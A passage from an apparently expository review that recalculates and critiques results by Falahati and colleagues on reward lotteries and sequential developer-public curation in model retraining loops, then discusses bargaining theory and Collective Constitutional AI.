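When a group had 30% of the picks, the second class almost vanished. The entropy was 0.036, so at most about 0.6% of the images were outside the most common class. This upper limit was about 2.4% for a group with 20% of the picks and 0.1% for a group with 10%.

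This is the paper's most important negative result, because minorities most need protection. Falahati and colleagues call it partial collapse toward the dominant preference, but don't reconcile it with their theorem. In the large-pool theory, a group with 30% of the picks loses its basin only if the leakage is at least 0.43, which means a reward gap of 0.85 or less. Pools of three or fewer could also explain the result. Neither explanation seems likely if the experiment used Ferbach and colleagues' setup, with a reward scale of 5 and pools of about 20. Falahati and colleagues report neither value, so the cause is unknown.

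The entropy also changes irregularly. It falls from 0% to 10% and from 20% to 30%, then jumps at 40%. The Fréchet inception distance improves smoothly over the same range, although the class proportions hardly change between 0% and 30%. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues reported in *Embrace the Diversity*, an earlier workshop paper on the two-reward version, that a single parameter gives fine-grained control over the balance between the two preferences. That fits the results for points in the plane, but on CIFAR-10 the balance shifts abruptly somewhere between 30% and 40%. The later paper also describes q as controlling a trade-off between quality and diversity, but this table shows no trade-off, since the Fréchet inception distance and the entropy are both best at an even split.

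### Checking the formulas

The numerical checks look much better for minorities. The experimenters applied the infinite-pool update rule for 50 rounds, with q between 0.1 and 0.9 and the preferred points up to 8 apart. The first basin's share stayed within the proved bounds in every case they tabulated. With q = 0.1, it ended at 9.0% to 9.5%. In a related check, the share typically differed from q by about 13 percentage points when the preferred points were 1 apart, and by less than 1 point when they were 2 or more apart.

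These calculations confirm that the update rule behaves as the theorem predicts. They can't show that a trained model follows the rule, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that it may not.

Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The bounds and shares in the table are identical at distances 2 and 4 for every value of q, although Falahati and colleagues write that the bounds tighten exponentially with distance. They also write that outputs outside the basins disappear faster when the preferred points are further apart, with a logarithmic-scale slope of about −1.3 at distance 2 and −13.6 at distance 8. But their table has slopes between −0.57 and −0.59 at all four distances.

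Another experiment varied the pool size from 16 to 1,024 candidates in a 20-round toy loop. For pools of 256 or more, the curves for average reward and diversity nearly coincided, while with 16 or 32 candidates both measures changed more slowly. Falahati and colleagues take this as support for using the large-pool formula in practice. But their smallest pool is four times the size of Midjourney's, and they didn't measure whether a minority's basin survives in small pools, where the theory predicts trouble.

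### Reward models trained on human ratings

A classifier's probability for "airplane" is a poor measure of what people value. The experimenters therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 loop with three reward models: PickScore and ImageReward, which predict people's preferences among images generated from text prompts, and the LAION aesthetic predictor. CIFAR-10 images have no prompts, and the paper doesn't specify what text, if any, PickScore and ImageReward received.

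With a single reward model, the Fréchet inception distance worsened to between 60 and 72. Even lotteries between two models kept it between 52 and 58, and a lottery among all three kept it near 44. The classes don't determine these rewards, so this result follows less automatically than the previous one.

The experimenters also measured each reward's variance across the model's outputs. When the lottery was only between PickScore and ImageReward, the variance of the aesthetic score fell to about the level seen with a single reward. It stayed much higher in lotteries that included the aesthetic score. So using two reward models did not preserve the variation that a third measures, and a group whose reward isn't in the lottery shouldn't expect the other rewards to preserve the variation it cares about.

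All three reward models reflect broadly similar ideas of an attractive or well-made image. None represents a group with distinct values, so pooling them is closer to averaging three imperfect measures of quality than to settling a disagreement. The variance of a score is also an indirect measure of coverage, because it can be high when many images score badly, even if the generative model no longer produces the images a group likes best.

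### Two preferred text lengths

In the text experiment, the two groups had different target word counts, and each group's reward was minus the difference between a text's word count and the group's target. In each round, the experimenters picked 200 texts from a pool, with even shares for the two groups and a temperature of 0.5, and trained the model on them. They then generated 200 new texts, filtered them by the same rule and added those that were kept to the pool. After 20 rounds, the entropy of the text lengths was higher when the two targets were further apart.

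Falahati and colleagues interpret this as the model hedging between the two objectives instead of settling on one compromise length. But a model that had kept both preferences would write texts of two lengths, and entropy would be even higher if the model had learned neither target well and wrote texts of many lengths.

The ideal loop wouldn't produce the reported increase in entropy with the distance between targets. At a temperature of 0.5, a text that misses its target length by one word is only 14% as likely to win as one that hits it. The loop would end with only the two target lengths and an entropy of 1 bit, whether the targets were 5 or 50 words apart. The reported increase must therefore come from something else, such as texts of intermediate length that selection had not yet removed.

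A histogram of the lengths would settle the question. The closest evidence is a remark in the appendix that texts near both targets remained in use as the distance grew. The remark gives no numbers, so it's unclear how many texts were near either target.

Entropy has proved misleading in other kinds of training too. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares several methods for keeping a model's answers varied. Two, R1-Zero-Div and DQO, raised entropy substantially without a corresponding improvement in reasoning. The method with the best average reasoning score had relatively high entropy compared with other methods that reuse earlier answers, but not compared with all the methods tested.

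The pool also began with 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the experimenters apparently left them in. If so, the loop had reference data throughout, but the theorem is about loops without reference data.

### Helpfulness and safety

The experiment closest to commercial practice used Qwen-2.5-1.5B. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset for training language models on feedback. The experimenters used Bradley–Terry selection to choose among the responses and trained the model on the winners. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored helpfulness. Llama Guard, a program that detects unsafe content, scored safety as 1 minus the probability that the response was unsafe.

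Selecting only for helpfulness or only for safety made the model worse on the other measure. An even lottery between the two rewards kept both scores at what Falahati and colleagues call competitive levels. It also kept the wording more varied, with about 0.60 of two-word sequences distinct (a measure called distinct-2), compared with 0.47 to 0.49 under a single reward. The lottery limited the growth of perplexity on text outside the training set to roughly 6, compared with 8 or 9.

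This shows that the method can work with a real language model and rewards that developers use. It's weaker evidence that two groups can each keep what they value. For most ordinary requests, a response can be both helpful and safe, so the two rewards needn't have separate basins. The model could satisfy both by producing one kind of response, and the reported averages don't show whether it did. A better test would use rewards that no single response can satisfy together, such as those of readers who want opposite styles or disagree about a moral question.

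Selection for safety may also have been weak. The safety scores of two responses can differ by at most 1, so at temperature 1 the safest possible response would be chosen over the most unsafe one only 73% of the time. Some of the lost variety may therefore come from repeatedly training a small model on a few hundred of its own responses.

### The missing comparisons

No experiment compares pluralistic curation with a smoothing or entropy method. The appendix lists "baseline comparisons" among the experiments but has no section with their results. The baselines that appear all use a single reward. Falahati and colleagues mention temperature scaling and entropy-based sampling only in their review of earlier research, and call such techniques often heuristic.

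A single reward at a higher temperature would be an especially useful baseline, because a lottery also weakens selection. If a feature slightly raises the score from one of three reward models and doesn't affect the other two, it gains probability about a third as fast as it would under the first model alone, which is roughly the effect of tripling the temperature. After 25 rounds, a loop that is collapsing slowly can look much like one that has stopped, so the results with learned image rewards may partly reflect slower selection.

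Another useful baseline would select by the sum of the rewards. The theory predicts that this would eliminate one of two distant favourites, whereas a lottery would keep both. Without this comparison, we can't tell from the experiments whether the benefit comes from the lottery or from using more than one reward. For helpfulness and safety, the sum might work as well as the lottery.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* also describes multiplying each sample's reward by its total distance from the other samples. This favours variety directly and works with only one reward. A test on CIFAR-10 with a 70:30 split of picks could show whether this bonus keeps the minority's class when the lottery loses it.

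## Two curators selecting one after the other

In the lottery, each selection belongs to one group. Outputs can also pass through two filters in turn: a developer chooses which outputs to train on, and users of the released model then choose which of its outputs to share or keep. The researchers who proposed the lottery studied this sequence as well. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, give the developer a fixed reward r_O and the public a fixed reward r_P. Each round has four steps:

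1. The developer draws candidates from the dataset and picks among them by Bradley–Terry selection, using r_O.
2. The developer trains the next model on these picks.
3. The public picks among the new model's outputs by Bradley–Terry selection, using r_P.
4. The public's picks join the dataset, which supplies the developer's candidates in the next round.

The original data stay in the dataset but become a negligible part of it over time.

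### Three stated outcomes

A curator's optima are the outputs it rewards most highly. Falahati and colleagues state a theorem for each way the two curators' sets of optima can relate to each other.

- If the developer and the public have the same optima, only those survive.
- If the sets overlap, only the shared optima survive. Suppose the developer rates sonnets and limericks highest, while the public rates limericks and haiku highest. The model ends up writing only limericks.
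- If the sets have nothing in common, the model ends up producing the developer's optima, and among these only the ones the public likes best. Suppose the developer gives all rhymed poems the same top reward, while the public prefers free verse but minds loose rhyme less than strict rhyme. The model ends up writing loosely rhymed poems.

In all three cases the probability of everything else shrinks exponentially, and the surviving outputs keep their original proportions to each other.

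Falahati and colleagues call the first outcome a consensus trap and suggest that some disagreement may be necessary to keep a model's outputs varied, but their own theorems suggest that disagreement reduces variety. If both curators had rated sonnets and limericks highest, both forms would have survived. The public's preference for haiku over sonnets eliminated the sonnets, and the haiku disappeared anyway.

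They also regard the overlapping case as a failure, because only the lowest common denominator remains. Variety is lost, but both curators still get the highest reward they could have had, because limericks are among the top-rated poems of each.

### Where the developer's priority comes from

The disjoint case gives the developer much more power than the public. In the published equations, this comes from the training step. The next model's distribution equals the developer's selection from the current model:

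p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · H_O(x),

where H_O is the selection weight under r_O. The public's selection produces a separate distribution, which feeds the dataset. The developer's next candidates should come from that dataset, but the equations assume that the dataset has about the same distribution as the current model. The public's picks therefore drop out.

Taken literally, this is a loop with one curator. All the developer's optima survive, and the public can't choose among them. That contradicts the theorems for overlapping and disjoint optima, in which the public has an effect. The natural alternative is to let the public select from the new model's outputs and start the next round from those selections. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the two update rules, assuming large pools.

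| Optima | Survivors in the theorems | Only the developer's picks count | Both selections count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | The shared optima | The shared optima | The shared optima |
| Overlapping | The shared optima | All the developer's optima | The shared optima |
| Disjoint | The developer's optima that the public likes best | All the developer's optima | The outputs with the highest sum of rewards |

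Neither rule yields all three theorems. The proofs are in an extended version of the paper and may rely on a further condition that the published equations omit. The calculations here test only the published equations, so they don't show how the extended version derives the disjoint case.

### When both selections count

With large pools, the two selections together give

p_(t+1)(x) is proportional to p_t(x) · e^(r_O(x) + r_P(x)).

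The order in which the curators select doesn't matter, because the factors e^(r_O(x)) and e^(r_P(x)) have the same product either way. The loop is the same as one with a single curator whose reward is r_O + r_P, so the collapse theorem applies and only the outputs with the highest combined reward remain.

The sum need not favour the developer. Suppose the model can write three kinds of poem, equally often at the start.

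| Kind of poem | Developer's reward | Public's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rhyme | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Loose rhyme | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Free verse | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Loose rhyme makes up 71% of the poems after one round and 99.9% after five, because its share grows by a factor of e^1.6, or almost 5, relative to each of the other two in every round. Under the disjoint-case theorem, strict rhyme should take over instead, because the two sets of optima are disjoint and strict rhyme is the developer's only optimum.

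Small pools give the same winner, but the curator who goes first gets a slight advantage. This advantage is far too small to decide which outputs survive. With pairs, loose rhyme has 51.9% after one round whichever curator goes first, while strict rhyme has 25.0% if the developer goes first and 23.1% if the public does.

A developer can get that power by selecting more strongly. Its selection can be n times as strong as the public's if it uses a lower temperature or selects n times for each selection by the public. Strict rhyme then totals 2n and loose rhyme totals 1.8n + 1.8, so strict rhyme wins only if n is greater than 9. In a model with a finite set of outputs, a strong enough developer always produces the result in the disjoint-case theorem, whether it selects first or second.

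These figures assume that each round's picks replace the previous data. If the picks join a growing dataset instead, as in step 4, the same poems win but much more slowly. When every round adds as many poems as there were at the start, loose rhyme makes up 77% of the dataset after five rounds. The original poems still make up a sixth of it, and that fraction falls only in proportion to 1/t. The theorems' exponential rates apply to a loop that discards its old data. With a growing dataset, the developer keeps drawing from the original poems too, so the probability of the losing poems can't fall exponentially.

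### Sequence and lottery compared

The lottery averages an output's two selection weights, while sequential selection multiplies them. This matters a lot for rare outputs. Suppose the only outputs are rhymed poems and free verse, each curator gives its favourite kind 2.3 and the other 0, and free verse has become very rare.

| Weight of free verse | Large pool | Pool of four |
|---|---|---|
| Under the public's reward | 10 | 3.08 |
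| Under the developer's reward | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Lottery with equal shares (average) | 5.05 | 1.60 |
| One selection after the other (product) | 1 | 0.40 |

Free verse recovers in both columns under the lottery. Under sequential selection, it stays rare in large pools, and in pools of four its probability falls by 60% each round. The same algebra gives a product below 1 for every finite pool size. So with mirrored preferences like these, the less common kind can disappear even though both curators select equally strongly.

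In large pools, the two kinds keep their starting proportions, but only because their sums are exactly equal. If the developer gave rhymed poems 2.4 instead of 2.3, a pool that started evenly split would have 148 times as many rhymed poems as free verse after 50 rounds. A lottery with equal shares would settle at about 51:49.

Compromises also displace the groups' favourites more easily when the curators select in sequence. In the earlier calculation for the lottery, an output acceptable to both groups displaced their favourites if each group rated it less than 0.60 below its own favourite. With sequential selection, it displaces them if its two ratings sum to more than 2.3, so each group can rate it up to 1.15 below its favourite.

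### Truthful reporting and the order of play

Falahati and colleagues also consider whether a curator could gain by selecting according to a false reward. They measure each curator's utility by its average true reward in the final model, and state that selecting by the true reward is at least as good as selecting by any false one, whatever the other curator does.

If the convergence theorems hold, neither curator gains by misreporting its preferences. An honest developer ends up with outputs it rates highest, so it can't do better by lying. The public can only choose among the outputs the developer leaves, and it does best by choosing the ones it really prefers. If the public's picks never reach the model, its report has no effect, so honesty is trivially optimal for it too. The result fails when both selections count, because a curator can then win by exaggerating its reward for its favourite.

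A further theorem concerns who goes first. It states that no asymmetric sequential mechanism can have all of these properties:

- The outcome is the same whichever curator goes first.
- No other distribution would be better for one curator without being worse for the other, a condition that economists call Pareto optimality.
- The outcome is unique for each pair of rewards, regardless of the starting model and of how ties are broken.

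If "asymmetric" means that the order affects the outcome, the theorem is true by definition, because such a mechanism lacks the first property. The loop in which both selections count is sequential, but with large pools it is not asymmetric in this sense. In the example with three kinds of poem, it has every property on the list. Loose rhyme wins in either order and from any starting model that includes it, and no mixture of poems gives both curators at least 1.8. The outcome depends on the starting model only when there is an exact tie for the highest sum.

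In a thesis covering both the lottery and sequential curation, Falahati concludes that the order in which preferences are applied "plays a critical role". The calculations support the narrower conclusion that it matters greatly whose picks the developer trains on and how strongly each curator selects, but that the order matters little if both selections count equally.

### The experiment with points in a plane

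Falahati and colleagues tested the theorems with points in a plane. Each curator had a preferred circle of radius 1 and gave points inside it a reward of 1 and points outside it a reward of −2 times their distance from the edge. This reward drops from 1 to 0 at the edge, although the theorems assume continuous rewards.

The dataset began with 1,000 points spread evenly over a 10-by-10 square. In each of 100 rounds, the developer selected 100 points at a temperature of 0.5. The experimenters fitted a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to these points and generated 200 new points from it. The public then selected 50 of the new points to add to the dataset.

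When both curators preferred the same circle, the points gathered inside it. When the centres were 1.5 apart, the circles overlapped and the points gathered in the overlap. This second result is evidence that the public's picks reached the model, because if only the developer's picks had counted, points in the rest of the developer's circle would also have survived. The experiment is therefore closer to the loop in which both selections count than to the published recursion.

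For the disjoint case, the experimenters put the centres 3 apart. They report that the points moved first to the developer's circle and then to the part of it the public preferred. They take this to confirm the developer's first-mover advantage.

The sum of rewards can explain this without any first-mover advantage. The developer's circle is centred at (0, 0) and the public's at (3, 0). With equal temperatures, the sum is highest at (1, 0) and (2, 0), where the circles come closest to each other, and the two points tie at −1. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the developer's reward in the exponent. If the public selected at the ordinary temperature of 1, the total becomes 0 at (1, 0) and −3 at (2, 0), which favours the developer's side. Falahati and colleagues list a temperature for the developer but none for the public. Even if both temperatures were 0.5, the curators selected different numbers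 of points from pools of different sizes, which could also have broken the tie.

To isolate the effect of going first, an experimenter would need to give both curators the same temperature and pool size, then run the loop in both orders.

The original 1,000 points also stayed in the dataset and still made up a sixth of it after 100 rounds. The developer could therefore pick from points that the public had never filtered, while the public saw only what the model produced from the developer's picks. This may have helped the developer during those rounds, but the effect would fade as the dataset grew.

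### The experiment with GPT-2

The second experiment used GPT-2 and rewards based on the number of words in a text. The dataset began with 10,000 sentences from WikiText-2. In each round, the developer selected 1,000 sentences and trained the model on them for two passes. The model then generated 2,000 responses, and the public selected 1,000 of those.

The preferred lengths in the description of the experiment differ from those in the caption of the figure that shows the results.

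| Case | Lengths in the text (developer; public) | Lengths in the caption (developer; public) | Reported average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same optima | 4; 4 | 4; 4 | 4 |
| Overlapping optima | 2–4; 4–6 | 1–3; 3–5 | About 3–4 |
| Disjoint optima | 1–3; 5–6 | 3–4; 5–6 | About 4 |

The result in the disjoint case agrees with the theorem only if the caption's ranges are correct. With those ranges, four words is the length in the developer's range closest to the public's range, as the theorem predicts. With the ranges in the text, four words lies between the two ranges and satisfies neither curator, so the model would have reached a compromise that the theorem excludes. When discussing the results, Falahati and colleagues call 3–4 words the developer's preferred range, which suggests that the caption is right.

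Even then, an average of four words is weak evidence. A model would have this average if it wrote only four-word texts, which would satisfy only the developer, or if it wrote three-word and five-word texts equally often, producing texts that each curator likes. The overlapping case has the same problem. The curators share a single length, which is four words according to the text and three according to the caption, and the reported average doesn't settle at either length.

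The original sentences probably influenced these results too. If the public's picks were added to the dataset as in the theory, the original sentences would still make up half of it after ten rounds. By then, the model with a shared target of four words had already converged.

The two experiments also don't make clear whether agreement between curators speeds up convergence. Falahati and colleagues report that the points converged fastest when both curators had the same optima, but they describe convergence rates as inversely proportional to the degree of alignment in their summary of findings. When both selections count, the speed depends on how far the highest sum of rewards exceeds the others, and this gap can be larger for curators with different optima than for curators who agree.

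### The impossibility theorem

The most ambitious claim in *The Alignment Game* is an impossibility theorem. It states that, whenever the two curators' optima differ, a loop can't meet all of these conditions:

1. Full coverage: outputs that only the developer rates highest keep a positive probability in the long run, and so do outputs that only the public rates highest.
2. Symmetric influence: swapping the two curators' rewards doesn't change the final distribution.
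3. Independence of the start: any two starting models that can produce every possible output lead to the same final distribution.

Full coverage is stricter than coverage as used so far. In the limerick example, each curator still gets poems it rates highest, but full coverage fails because the sonnets and haiku are gone.

The convergence theorems of Falahati and colleagues show that, in their sequential loop, full coverage fails whenever the two curators' optima differ. If the sets of optima overlap, everything outside the overlap disappears, and if they are disjoint, the public's optima disappear. Giving the developer more influence, or accepting a dependence on the starting model, would not bring those outputs back. Designers of this loop therefore lack the choice that Falahati and colleagues infer they must make between homogenisation, unequal influence and a permanent effect of the starting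 model.

The loop in which both selections count comes closer to a real trade-off. With a finite set of outputs and large pools, it always meets the symmetry condition. Full coverage requires an exact tie for the highest sum of the two ratings, between an output that only the developer rates highest and one that only the public rates highest. Tied outputs keep their original proportions, so the final distribution depends on the starting one. The loop therefore can't have both full coverage and independence from the starting distribution, and designers couldn't get both by giving up symmetry.

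### A lottery that meets all three conditions

The theorem is formally stated for the developer and the public, but Falahati and colleagues claim more generally that "no recursive BT-based curation mechanism" can meet the conditions, where BT stands for Bradley–Terry. Their own pluralistic curation is such a mechanism, since it applies Bradley–Terry selection to every pool after drawing the reward at random. Yet a simple case of it meets all three conditions, according to a calculation from their update rule. They do not state this result.

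Suppose a model can produce two outputs, a rhymed poem and a free-verse poem. One curator prefers the rhymed poem and the other prefers the free-verse poem by the same margin. Each makes half of the selections.

The symmetry condition holds because the curators have equal shares, so swapping their rewards leaves the update unchanged. The other two conditions follow from the limiting-share formula for uniform basins. With equal shares and equal leakage, the loop converges to 50:50 from any starting mix that includes both poems.

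With a leakage of 0.1 and a starting share of 1%, the rhymed poem's share rises to 4.6%, 16.6%, 34.3%, 44.4%, 48.1% and 49.4% over the first six rounds. The leakage factors need not be equal. With factors of 0.1 and 0.3, the formula gives a split of 66:34, again from any start.

The example also works with small pools of at least three candidates. In a pool with one rhymed poem and two copies of the free-verse poem, at a leakage of 0.1, the rhymed poem wins 83% of the time when the curator who likes rhyme decides and 5% of the time when the other curator does. The average is 44%, more than the one-third expected by chance, so the less common poem gains. In a pair with one of each, the two chances are 91% and 9%, which average to exactly 50%. Pairs therefore leave the model at its starting proportions, and the third condition fails.

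The counterexample depends on the curators sharing no optimum. If the model could also produce a poem that both rate highest, that poem would have a larger selection weight than either of the others under any lottery between the two rewards, and it would eventually displace them. So when the optima overlap, the lottery can't provide full coverage, as the theorem states. But the theorem is worded generally, and it fails when the optima are disjoint, which is when the curators conflict most.

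The result is also harder to make independent of the starting model when the model can produce many outputs, because poems that get the same rewards from every curator keep their original ratio, as in the plateau case. With a thousand equally good rhymed poems and a thousand equally good free-verse poems, the equal lottery brings the two kinds to 50:50 from any starting mix, but the proportions within each kind still depend on the original model. A lottery can fully meet the third condition only if no such ties survive, and then two curators generally end up with at most two outputs.

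The theorem therefore doesn't rule out every recursive use of Bradley–Terry selection. The lottery uses the same selection rule and avoids the impossibility, even though Falahati and colleagues attribute the impossibility to that rule's properties. The sequential loop excludes full coverage because of how it combines the curators' choices, either by dropping the public's picks or by multiplying the two selection weights. A designer can change how the choices are combined and still use Bradley–Terry selection.

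## Negotiating the selection rule

Falahati and colleagues interpret their lottery as a bargain between groups, but in their experiments the researchers chose the rewards and shares. In negotiated curation, the curators would have to agree on these and on several other things that the theory takes as given.

### What the curators would have to settle

The first decision would be who takes part. A lottery can't be relied on to protect a group whose reward is left out of it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from everyone a system will affect. Developers could then draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone else. Small children and others who can't easily state their preferences would need someone to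 represent them. In practice, developers have often recruited raters through crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk.

The curators also need to agree on each group's share of the picks. If every person has equal weight, a small group can lose its outputs. With leakage of 0.1, this happens to any group with less than about 9% of the picks, even in very large pools. The curators might therefore agree on a minimum share, which would give each member of a small group more influence than each member of a large one. This would violate anonymity, the principle that it shouldn't matter who cast which vote. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether this principle should always apply to AI training.

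The lottery also needs a common reward scale, because a group that doubles its rewards lowers its leakage. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that pairwise comparisons from many people can't reveal how strongly they feel. Suppose readers prefer poem A to poem B in 60% of comparisons. This would happen if everybody rated A higher by 0.41. It would also happen if 65% of readers rated A higher by 2.5 and the other 35% rated B higher by 8, but then B would have the higher average reward. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person, or choices of the best of three, can reveal much more, under some assumptions about the population.

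Finally, the curators need to know what happens if talks fail and when they can reopen the agreement. Reopening it late may not help. Suppose rhyme readers make every selection for ten rounds and give rhymed poems a reward 2.3 higher than free verse. Under the large-pool formula, an initially even mix ends up with about one free-verse poem in 10 billion. A new agreement could give free-verse readers half the picks, but they would have almost no free verse to pick unless somebody had kept the original data. In their paper on sequential curation, Falahati and colleagues name fixed preferences as a limitation and call for a feedback loop that is "transparent, contestable, and fair".

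### How the fallback shapes a bargain

Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) derives his bargaining rule from four conditions for a reasonable agreement between two parties:

- No other possible outcome is better for both parties.
- If the parties are in identical positions, they get the same utility.
- Measuring one party's utility on a different scale doesn't change the agreement.
- Removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change it either.

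Only Nash's rule meets all four conditions. It chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Doubling one party's utilities doubles every product, so the same outcome still has the largest one. Nash's rule therefore doesn't require the parties' utilities to be on a common scale, as the lottery does.

The two groups of poetry readers from the earlier example each give their favourite kind of poem a reward of 0, loosely rhymed poems −1 and the other group's favourite −4. They can agree on any mix of the three kinds, and each group's utility is its average reward. The table shows Nash's solution for four disagreement points. These figures, and those in the next two subsections, are calculations, not published results.

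| If talks fail (strict rhyme : free verse) | Agreed mix | Rhyme readers' average reward, before and after | Free-verse readers' average reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | All loose rhyme | −2, −1 | −2, −1 |
| 75:25 | 33% strict, 67% loose | −1, −0.67 | −3, −2 |
| 90:10 | 73% strict, 27% loose | −0.4, −0.27 | −3.6, −3.2 |
| 100:0 | All strict rhyme | 0, 0 | −4, −4 |

The readers' preferences are the same in every row. Only the fallback differs, and it largely determines the result. When the developer's fallback is to train only on rhyme readers' picks, those readers have nothing to gain from talks, so they have no reason to give anything up.

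Parties can also try to change the fallback. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations involving threats. In a retraining loop, a developer might threaten to ignore the public's picks, and users might threaten to stop sharing the model's outputs.

Another fallback is a separate model for each group. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a party of diners who split up because they can't agree on a restaurant. If having a separate model is as bad for each group as losing c in reward, and c is greater than 1, both groups prefer a shared model that writes only loose rhyme. Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily and might come into conflict. A national government may also want one system for all its citizens.

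Nash's conditions have reasonable alternatives. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four conditions leads to a different unique solution, in which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have got. With a fallback of 60:40 in the poetry example, Nash's rule gives only loose rhyme, while theirs keeps one strictly rhymed poem in nine. The curators would also have to choose between such rules.

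### A compromise that the lottery removes

Here, as in the earlier example with graded rewards, an equal lottery eliminates a compromise that both groups prefer. With an even mixture of strict rhyme and free verse, each group loses 4 on half the poems, or 2 on average, while with loose rhyme each group loses only 1. If all three kinds start with a third of the output, loose rhyme still falls to 9% after five rounds and 2% after ten.

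Negotiators would instead choose loose rhyme over the mixture. Even if each group's fallback were −4, as in the weighted Nash theorem, the product of gains would be 3 · 3 = 9 for loose rhyme and 2 · 2 = 4 for the mixture.

How bad this is depends on how people use the model. The comparison assumes that readers get one poem at a time. If they get four and keep the best, as Midjourney users do with images, the even mixture leaves out a given reader's favourite kind only one time in 16. The average loss is then 4/16 = 0.25, and both groups prefer the mixture to loose rhyme. With two poems at a time, both options have an average loss of 1. Curators who bargain over average reward could therefore give up a mixture that would serve them better.

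The groups could also agree to lose variety. In the first row of the table, a successful negotiation replaces two kinds of poem with one. Nash's rule protects each group's gains, so variety survives only if the groups value it and include it in their utilities.

The curators may need a different selection rule to carry out an agreement. If they agree on loose rhyme alone, they could select by the sum of the two rewards, which is −2 for loose rhyme and −4 for each favourite. If they agree on a mix of one third strict and two thirds loose, they could set quotas and select separately within each kind, much as Mitchell did when he took ten documents from each domain.

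### When exaggeration pays

In the lottery, a group can gain by overstating how much it dislikes the other group's outputs. This lowers its leakage, because it then almost never picks those outputs. Curators who choose by hand can do the same by always picking their favourite kind when the pool contains one.

Suppose each group has half the picks and a leakage of 0.1. If both report honestly, the split is 50:50. If one group exaggerates enough to bring its leakage to zero, its share rises to 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. If both groups do this, the split returns to 50:50.

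With unequal shares, the result depends on who exaggerates. The next table shows the minority's share of the output when it has 30% of the picks.

| | Majority honest | Majority exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Minority honest | 25.6% | 22.2% |
| Minority exaggerates | 33.3% | 30.0% |

Each group does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does. In this example the damage is modest, and if both exaggerate, the minority gets exactly its share of the picks. The greater risk is that two groups that pretend to dislike everything except their favourites will eliminate a compromise that both find nearly as good, even if it would have taken over under honest selection.

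Selecting by the sum of rewards keeps the compromise in the poetry example but is much easier to manipulate. If rhyme readers overstate all their penalties by a factor of more than three, strict rhyme has the highest sum and takes over completely. The truthful-reporting theorem of Falahati and colleagues assumes a different outcome of sequential curation, so it doesn't apply to either rule.

Conitzer and colleagues discuss using the median, which removes this incentive when people rate outputs on a scale. Suppose one rater gives a response 3 and two others give it 6, so the average is 5. By reporting 0, the first rater can pull the average down to 4, closer to the 3 they think it deserves. The median stays at 6 either way. But if a retraining loop used the median rating as its reward, and 70% of readers preferred rhyme, the median would follow the majority's ratings. The loop would have a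 single reward, and free verse would disappear even if everyone rated honestly.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Members of the public have already helped set the rules for training a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The project builds on Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles, called the constitution, and a language model uses them to judge which of two responses is better. Those judgements guide the training.

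The researchers recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because participants in a pilot had struggled with the task. The process had four main steps:

1. **Propose and vote.** On Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions, participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and added their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation left 275 statements, after the researchers had removed duplicates and unusable entries.
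2. **Find opinion groups.** An algorithm sorted participants by their votes. It found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.
3. **Rank by agreement across groups.** Each statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the second. The researchers took the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
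4. **Train.** They merged similar statements, rewrote them as instructions and trained one model on this Public constitution. They trained another on Anthropic's Standard constitution, with everything else the same.

The score has the same form as Nash's product, with zero agreement as the disagreement point. Both groups count equally despite their different sizes. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so a statement needed agreement from at least 72.3% of each group to be included. A statement with equal agreement in both groups needed about 85% in each.

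This makes the Public constitution a list of common ground. A principle that one group cared about deeply and the other opposed could not get in. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026)

 objects that the process is still a kind of rule by the majority. The product score answers this only in part, since it protects the two groups that the algorithm found but not a minority too small to form a group of its own. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* nevertheless considers a written constitution easier for the public to understand and debate than the choices of crowdworkers.

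About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The Public one put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness in human comparisons (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

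The models were about equally capable, and the Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When Huang and colleagues asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model declined to answer.

On political questions, however, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. A constitution built from common ground seems to have made the model more neutral rather than better at expressing each group's views.

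The process also gave all principles equal standing, which left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, notes that researchers had yet to investigate how far such models follow specific principles. Another later paper, *Chain of Alignment* (2024), proposes combining public input with expert knowledge.

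### Choosing a voting rule

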